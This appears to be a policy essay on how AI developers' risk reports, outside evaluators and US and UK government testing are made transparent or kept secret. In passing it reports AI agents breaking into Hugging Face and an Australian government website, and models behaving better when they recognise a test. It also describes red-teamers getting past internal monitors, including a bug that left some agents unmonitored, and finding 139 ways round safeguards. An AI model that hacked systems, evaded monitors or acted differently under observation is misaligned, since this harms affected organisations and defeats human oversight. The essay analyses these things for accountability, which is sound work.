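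ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the main criticism of California's law, that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI, a campaign group, expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Cal OES mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and a quarterly summary is of little use if nobody there can tell a sound risk assessment from a poor one.

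Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this. They describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. They say California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One contributor to their report, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES, so the office is at least hiring people who know the field. Two others who worked on the report have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, which readers may want to consider when weighing its recommendation to trust developers to design their own practices.

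Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends a light law, arguing that disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets lawmakers respond to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* likewise presents structured transparency as a way to build the evidence for later rules. This is a reasonable plan when nobody knows which rules would work, but it requires the evidence to reach the state. Cal OES reads the current definitions as not requiring OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face break-in.

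A lower threshold would bring in more reports, some of them trivial. Airline passengers warned of thousands of bomb hoaxes would have learned to ignore the warnings, and staff in a small office could start to ignore reports too. But a regulator can cope with false alarms better than the public can, because officials can sort reports by severity before anyone else sees them. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It might have covered the Hugging Face attack, though lawyers could have argued over whether the attack demonstrably increased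 that risk.

Critics also object that the company with the most to lose decides what to redact. Defenders reply that the company knows best which details would help an attacker, and that it must justify its redactions and keep the originals. In California these requirements are a weak safeguard, because someone in government has to suspect a problem before asking for the full text. The EU's safeguard is stronger because its AI Office has the full text from the start. But an office that holds unredacted reports from several companies is also a more valuable target for spies.

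Penalties affect how honest the reports are likely to be. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the top group and a much smaller share for OpenAI. Only the attorney general can sue. Under the AI Act, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

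In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could act autonomously over long periods. The group could make its accusation because the framework and the model's system card were public. But much of the evidence about the model's autonomy came from OpenAI, so outsiders couldn't easily settle the dispute.

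The confidential tier is much harder to track. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* shows that the channel for incident reports and internal-use summaries is open, but the records exemption keeps the public from learning which companies have used it. In the EU, the Code doesn't require the AI Office to publish even an anonymised count of the reports it receives. The first filings outsiders can inspect are therefore the frameworks and system cards that companies were mostly publishing already.

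California may add to its rules. On 18 November 2026 the state recommended new safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). Cal OES's first annual incident report is due before any of these recommendations is likely to become law. If the office does not change how it interprets the threshold, the report will leave out the Hugging Face break-in and probably the Medicare one.

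## Developers' risk reports and the outside evaluators who read them in full

California's regulator receives only summaries of a developer's internal assessments, and the EU's AI Office has to keep much of what it reads confidential. Under either arrangement, the public can't learn whether a redacted passage hides anything important. An outside evaluator who has read the full text can tell them without revealing the passage. A risk report is a developer's written argument about the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. Since 2025 Anthropic has shown unredacted risk reports to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, and METR has published its opinion of them.

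### Three versions of one report

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model and some internal ones, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve the report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the company's directors.

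The report reaches three audiences.

- Staff: many employees read the full text, although Anthropic may cut passages from the version for people with ordinary clearance.
- Outside reviewers: in a full external review, Anthropic removes only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. A reviewer may therefore see passages that an ordinary employee can't.
- The public: Anthropic may also remove trade secrets, personal details and anything that could help someone cause harm. It discloses that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason.

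Reasons for redaction under the policy "include but are not limited to" those it lists, so Anthropic could redact information because it is embarrassing without breaking its own rule. California law allows redactions only for the reasons named in the statute.

Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can declare a report significantly redacted. The Trust can also request a review of any report, which is useful because it doesn't depend on management's opinion of its own model.

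The policy sets sensible conditions for reviewers. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, their income and reputation should not depend entirely on companies like it, and the Trust must approve them. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They judge the evidence and reasoning, and say whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted passage bears on their disagreements with the company.

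### What METR said about the redactions

Anthropic (2025) tried the idea in a pilot report on sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by an AI model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic showed the redacted passages to METR and to Anthropic's own technical staff, and asked METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) received drafts with and without the redactions, and got more evidence in writing and in conversation.

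In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five passages redacted from the public version. Anthropic justified four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and that the public safety passage also protected the company's own security. It thought that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

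METR's main disagreements were about passages that everyone could read. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 in simulated situations and found no sign of dangerous goals. METR objected that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, and that Anthropic had not studied this enough. METR also knew of some mildly bad behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but said it was more confident of this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

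Access to the company's staff was more useful than access to the five passages. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed its assessment. Anthropic had used an automated scan to find training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those instead. It also admitted that there were methodological problems in an experiment testing whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR made both facts public in its review.

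Other answers stayed private. METR dropped one objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research. The review doesn't include the explanation, so readers have to trust that it was good. METR also didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave such information out of the report.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR removed two significant objections and six minor ones in response. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends reading the review of the original (METR, 2026). That is the right choice, because someone who read only the later review would learn that the corrected report was fairly good, but not how much correction it had needed.

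Anthropic kept the right to redact METR's review and, because the process was still a pilot, to veto its publication. It didn't use the veto, but METR did rephrase one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed the scale and training of its model since Opus 4.5. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

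### A missing answer in a staff survey

Anthropic argued in its first full risk report, also from February 2026, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. According to the report, none of them believed the model met the threshold.

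Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card that five of the 16 at first gave a less reassuring answer. Staff followed up with the five, and Anthropic counted all of them as having changed their minds. When METR reviewed this part of the report, Anthropic told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) lists this as a significant problem because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

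METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticises the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. The questionnaire also asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which may have encouraged people to play down what the model could do.

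Anthropic's public version contained a complete but inaccurate sentence, with no redaction to make a reader suspicious. A reviewer who checked only the redactions would have approved it. California's redaction rules have the same weakness.

METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, partly because of METR's own tests and partly because there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have evidence from public use.

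The review also arrived late. METR began it on 6 March and published it on 8 May, after Anthropic had given selected companies the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, to which METR says the review does not apply. METR had looked at only one part of the report, and Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any redactions, so the review couldn't help readers who saw in Anthropic's table of contents that the company had removed a whole appendix, including its title.

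### A gap that the full report did not mention

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons requests had not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), and outside vendors had vetted them, often poorly. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. No reader could have found the failure in the February report, which had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic originally said that the risk at that time was very low, and now says that it was low.

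Anthropic also had one of its models, Mythos 5, compare part of the August draft with internal messages, documents and code, and published the model's review. The review called that part candid but criticised the removal of an entire incident that it rated among the most informative about the models' alignment. It argued that Anthropic could have described the incident in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without the incident.

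A 24-minute review by the company's own product is a poor substitute for an independent one, but it drew on internal records that an outside reader of the report would not normally see. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked an outside evaluator to review the same incident, but had not done so when the report came out. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would at minimum request a review next time.

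### Three levels of access for evaluators

Outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information about it and little time (one week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example). In their January 2026 paper on dangerous capability tests, Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access, each including everything in the one before. A company could then say which level it gave an evaluator, and readers could judge how far to trust the result.

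| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Send queries and read the model's reasoning; use versions without safety training; switch off safety filters | Retrain it on the evaluator's own data; see the probability of each possible word and how the filters respond | Inspect and change its internal workings; test the filters directly |
| Training data | Which topics and sources the company excluded, and which dual-use topics it included | No more than Level 1 | Detailed contents, and how the company selected and filtered them |
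| How the model runs | Its standing instructions and the tools it can use | Technical settings and connections to data and other software | The design of the software that lets it act as an agent |
| The company's own tests | Statements about the results, including any that conflict | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list, with their design and measured performance | No more than Level 1 | Exact thresholds, safety training data and rules for staff access |
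| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest Level 1 access for minor updates and models that pose little risk, Level 2 for large jumps in ability, and Level 3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. In their own reading, these levels match the standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods in the EU's Code of Practice. They think developers could offer Level 2 now, but they knew of no outside evaluator who had yet been given full access to the internal workings of a closed commercial model.

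The survey of 16 employees shows how much an evaluator's level of access to the company's own tests can matter. At Level 1, an evaluator might have received only the statement that no participant thought the model met the threshold, which turned out to be wrong. At Level 2, the evaluator would have learned how Anthropic ran the survey and could have criticised the 50% cut-off. The evaluator could be sure of seeing the missing answer only with the full records at Level 3, unless the company volunteered it, as Anthropic did.

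Deeper access is also riskier. For example, an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to work out trade secrets such as the model's size. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

### Evaluators inside the company

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a bug that left some agents unmonitored while they did work assigned by other agents. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours. METR said that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone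 who didn't know the company's infrastructure, so an outsider who only read documents would probably have missed them.

The results went into METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR didn't mark every redaction, so readers can't locate them all, but they have METR's independent opinion on whether the redactions matter. None of the four companies had to approve the report before METR published it.

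In September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to make such access permanent. Evaluators would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic could redact information that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access, and the company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

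Commercial sensitivity is the easiest of Amodei's four grounds to abuse. A finding that a company's monitoring often fails could drive away customers or lower its share price, so almost any serious criticism would be commercially sensitive in the ordinary sense. His exception for unfavourable findings is meant to prevent this abuse, but the contract has to specify who decides when the two rules conflict.

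In October, however, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in private negotiations as of 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. They were discussing whether employees should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to forbid evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

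One person said the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. The companies then gave Reuters their own accounts.

- Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other.
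- OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Anthropic's distinction most restricts the firms that have the strongest reason to please it. A new evaluator hoping for a second contract would need approval for its first report. METR, which has other work and an established reputation, is better placed to resist pressure. Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said Faculty's access and reporting terms were still under discussion.

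The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable, but some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals partly because it resembled Opus 4.5. METR replied that the changes in scale and training might be too large for that argument to be very reassuring. The size of those changes is valuable to a competitor and also central to the disagreement. METR rephrased its objection to remove some of the supporting detail, which is probably about the best an evaluator can do in such a case.

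Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter: control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Because companies choose whom to invite back, they can influence evaluators without threatening them.

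The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The one-page document doesn't say how companies should carry it out, which leaves open who picks the evaluators, what they can see and who can cut material from their reports. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but a moral commitment wouldn't help an evaluator in a contract dispute.

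Inspectors in older industries have a stronger position than outside AI evaluators because they work for the government, so the company they inspect can't replace them with someone more agreeable. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and federal inspectors must be present when American slaughterhouses operate. Inspectors can still grow too friendly with the people they see every day, and Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating embedded evaluators and making them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed.

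### How much an evaluator could publish

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out four ways to report an assessment to the public. In all of them, the developer gets the full findings.

| What the public gets | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Least risk of exposing weaknesses, trade secrets or embarrassing findings, so developers may agree more readily | The public can't judge the review or press the developer to act on it |
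| A statement that the review took place, with its purpose and dates | Some openness at little risk | People may assume that the developer passed |
| A summary of the findings, the evaluator's access and its recommendations | Less work to prepare than a full report | Readers can't check the evidence, and the two sides may argue over what to include |
| A detailed report with methods and evidence | Readers can test the reasoning, and other developers can learn from it | More work, more disputes over redactions and more risk of exposing weaknesses, so developers may refuse |

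Charnock and colleagues warn that a summary might omit a near miss because nobody was hurt, even if the incident revealed an important weakness. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could make only narrow redactions, and evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Developers would also state publicly which recommendations they accept and how they plan to carry them out.

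Some agreements might include an exit clause, which lets a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public still learns that the review took place. If ten companies had reviews and three used the clause, a careful reader would suspect those three of bad results, even without knowing the details. But a company could draw the same suspicion by using the clause to protect a real secret. If only companies happy with their results publish reports, anyone who averages those reports will overestimate the industry's safety.

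Findings don't have to be published to reach people who can act on them. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators report serious problems to a named senior employee, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to a government body, which would get a largely unredacted report. This would cover weaknesses that are too dangerous to publish but too serious to leave to the company alone. Developers may resist the proposal because a report to the government could lead to legal action against them.

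### The edits to the Hugging Face report

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best available test of how much a developer's control over a report matters. OpenAI invited METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. The visit was planned for two days but grew to six, over three trips. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps in the data. They could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

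OpenAI had far broader redaction rights than Amodei later proposed. It could remove any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Almost everything the investigators learned from OpenAI's private transcripts was nonpublic, so the terms would apparently have let OpenAI remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

OpenAI redacted some nonpublic information. METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They disclosed these changes and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. The report describes the limits on that access and the significance of the redactions.

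The investigators say the editing left their conclusions intact. But changes of emphasis can affect what readers conclude, even if no facts are removed. For example, a reader who learns on the first page that the transcripts were incomplete until the final visit will trust the findings less than one who learns it in an appendix. Outsiders can't tell whether the edits had this effect unless they can compare the drafts. METR's practice of publishing its reviews of both the original and revised versions of Anthropic's reports would be a useful model.

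METR and Redwood also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Narrower redaction rights wouldn't remove that pressure, because the evaluators applied it to themselves. A legal duty to admit evaluators would do more to reduce it. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, so evaluators investigating a break-in like this one would probably still need an invitation.

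## US government tests of unreleased AI models

No federal law requires developers to give the US government a model before release, so the government, like private evaluators, sees only what developers agree to show it. But five large developers have agreed to government testing, and they may supply versions of their models that few other outsiders use. The government signed up additional developers during 2026, while telling the public less about the test results.

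### What the agencies receive

The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and the new agreements also allow tests in classified settings (The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*).

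Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose a publicly available model refuses 99 out of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. A tester learns that the refusals mostly work, but not how useful the model's help would be if someone tricked it into answering or ran a stolen copy without filters. With the safeguards off, the tester can measure how well the model can help with an attack. Transcripts of such tests need especially tight control.

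CAISI never had to tell the public much. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing. CAISI voluntarily published some assessments of models' abilities. The public can't tell from the figure of 40 evaluations which models had problems or whether anyone fixed them.

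The executive order of June 2026, which set up the voluntary 30-day review of leading models, moved much of the work towards the security agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The other agencies need only consult NIST. Developers who volunteer a model do so under nondisclosure terms and then help the government choose the "trusted partners" who get it next.

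The three lead agencies are not equally able to do this. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, notes that the administration has cut the cybersecurity agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. That probably leaves the NSA with most of the expertise. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted access to "all the models" but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House told developers that month that it would exclude models with openly downloadable weights from the scheme (ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*).

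### What the public learned in 2026

The Commerce Department announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Six days later, the link to the announcement led to an error message, and afterwards to CAISI's website. Reuters found this by checking the site (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the change.

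In June the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished the executive order. It said officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cites unnamed sources for both instructions. It also describes a dispute within the administration over who should run the testing, in which some of these sources may have taken a side. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the administration was cooperating closely, but did not directly address the instruction. CAISI continued to test models internally.

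On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a directive to Anthropic, and within ninety minutes the company had suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The bureau lifted its controls on 30 June. These details come from *Complaint* (2026), filed by the non-profit Protect Democracy in its lawsuit against the government, but the Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend a model. This intervention was hard to hide because customers were already using the models. If officials hold back a model that nobody outside the company has used, the public may see no sign of it.

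On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the testing framework was ready but would not describe it, saying that the details being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials went through it with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed sources for the decision to show the details only to companies that take part. A small developer deciding whether to volunteer would therefore have to join the process to learn its terms.

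Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It said it wanted only the unclassified rules, not the classified benchmark: the text, terms, participants, criteria for choosing trusted partners and legal authority. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads, answered for all four agencies and withheld every page (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

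| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and the confidentiality of official advice |
| A draft executive order from May | 7 | Confidentiality of official advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could use a model before release | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and commercial confidentiality |

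The national security ground is puzzling because freedom of information law limits it to properly classified information, and in August the White House official had called the framework unclassified. The official may have been mistaken, or the framework may have been classified later. An agency may classify a document after someone requests it, provided a senior official is personally involved or directs the decision. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

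VandeHei (2026) made the largest claim about the programme in a December Axios column, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. The column was mostly about the administration's request that developers pause some work relevant to breaking encryption.

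The column gives no source for its claim about rejected models, and no dates, reasons or model names. The "several" models might include the two that Anthropic suspended in June, which the public already knew about. The claim is still plausible, because officials have had the access and the motive since the summer, and VandeHei, who calls the government's conduct "smart, proactive thinking", is hardly hostile to them.

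If he is right, a voluntary scheme has at times worked like a licence. The executive order says that its testing section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also says that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who felt forced to delay a model would need another legal basis for a challenge. Most developers would probably comply anyway, having seen Anthropic lose two products in ninety minutes. Some of the delays may have been wise, but outsiders cannot tell a delay to fix a dangerous model from one that favours a competitor. Protect Democracy gives favouritism as one of its reasons for wanting the criteria.

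### The British institute loses its place

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had typically received new models before the public did, but in September 2026 it did not get early access to several. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access.

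The reason for the next exclusion is less certain. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Unnamed sources told Politico that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. ITPro asked the companies to confirm this but had not heard back when it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. An unnamed senior US official defended the practice to Politico on the grounds that the companies are American, and said it had been the policy for "every new frontier model".

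De Zoete's letter casts doubt on that last remark, because it says UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. American agencies may have finished testing Astra sooner. On this reading, the United States wants to test models first but does not object to Britain testing them second. However, if a company releases its model as soon as the American tests end, Britain gets it no earlier than the public does.

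The British have reason to care about this because a test can affect a country that has no part in it, as when OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian government website during a test. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) lists what governments could gain by pooling their work. Developers would face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. AI safety institutes could avoid repeating each other's research, and those without a frontier developer in their country would have more reason to trust those that have one.

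She also sets out the risks. A company whose secrets leak through a foreign institute may stop cooperating with its own country's institute, especially if no law requires it to. Test methods can show an attacker how to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, and even the results alone can point a rival towards research it would not otherwise have thought promising.

Her proposal sorts information by whether it contains a company's secrets and whether a leak would help someone build more capable systems or cause harm.

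- Share by default: standards for tests, definitions of an AI incident, testing software, and lessons about running an institute.
- Decide case by case: detailed test methods, forecasts of what models will be able to do, and test results once a model is on the market.
- Withhold from the wider network: results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. An institute might still share these with one trusted ally.

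Thurnherr assumed that the British and American institutes would both be insiders and would decide together what to share with everyone else. The September exclusions left Britain closer to the position of the other countries. It could still offer its own research in exchange, but it can't report on models it hasn't received.

A second tester is most useful if it works differently from the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each institute would find 60% of a model's serious weaknesses. If they search independently, together they find 84%, because both miss only 16% (40% of 40%). If the British copy the American tests, they will tend to miss the same weaknesses, and the total may stay near 60%. Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture". The two governments could avoid this by sharing all their findings but keeping some of their test methods separate.

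### What secrecy protects

The case for a secret benchmark is strong. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classifying the benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer who knew the questions could also train a model to do well or badly on them, which would make the score uninformative.

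Early testing also gives defenders a head start, as an embargo does for a software flaw, although the NSA may prefer to exploit any flaw that a model finds. A columnist at Semafor thinks the scheme's real purpose is the head start on offensive and defensive abilities, and that a government would naturally want to keep such abilities private.

He also reports that critics compare AI models with medicines and cars, which regulators don't approve using secret tests. The comparison is limited because publishing a hacking test may well help hackers, while publishing a crash test doesn't help anybody crash a car. But car makers know which vehicles need testing and what happens if one fails. For AI models, the equivalent rules are in the seven-page framework, which is separate from the benchmark. The columnist thinks there is little to hide because the science of testing AI models is so young. If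 so, outside criticism would be especially useful now, as Arthur Kantrowitz argued about secret military research.

Publishing the trusted partners' names carries some risk, because it could show attackers which companies to break into to reach a powerful model. However, Anthropic had publicly named many of the partners in Project Glasswing, its own early-access programme. The government said it withheld the names because they came from developers' confidential customer lists. That would not explain why it also withheld the criteria officials used to approve the partners.

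The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Both points may be true of the benchmark, but an earlier exercise at NIST is much harder to defend on those grounds.

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Virginia trying to defeat the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST ran the exercise with Rumman Chowdhury's organisation, Humane Intelligence. The researchers found 139 new ways round the safeguards. They also found that some categories in NIST's framework for AI risks were too vague to use. NIST completed a report but never published it, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relies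 on reporting by WIRED.

Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. They spoke anonymously, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the motive remains an allegation. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under Biden. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction.

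NIST had a good reason to withhold the methods. Company staff attended the exercise, so the people able to fix the systems could learn of the problems directly. But other developers' systems might have had the same weaknesses, and NIST could have published the number of successful attacks and the defects in its framework without helping attackers. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI plan called for much the same kind of testing, and agencies then had to plan it without a public account of the earlier exercise.

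### Who can check the testers

NIST can keep a report from the public without classifying it, by not publishing it. Some of the checks on official secrecy do not apply to reports withheld this way.

| Check | The NSA's classified tests | CAISI's unclassified work |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Intelligence committees, mostly behind closed doors | Science and commerce committees, which can hold open hearings |
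| Inspector general | The NSA's own | The Commerce Department's |
| Classification appeals | Available | Not available, since there is nothing to declassify |
| Courts | Judges can review a refusal to release records but tend to defer on national security | Judges can review a refusal, though NIST may cite trade secrets or internal deliberation |

Any test that CAISI runs in a classified setting belongs in the left-hand column, even though a civilian agency carries it out.

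US law requires intelligence agencies to keep two congressional committees informed of their activities. For covert actions, the president can limit this to eight senior members of Congress, and administrations have sometimes restricted other sensitive briefings in a similar way. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration told only a few members about an NSA warrantless surveillance programme. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president in 2003 that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff. A politician who heard about a model's benchmark scores in such a briefing would have much the same difficulty evaluating them.

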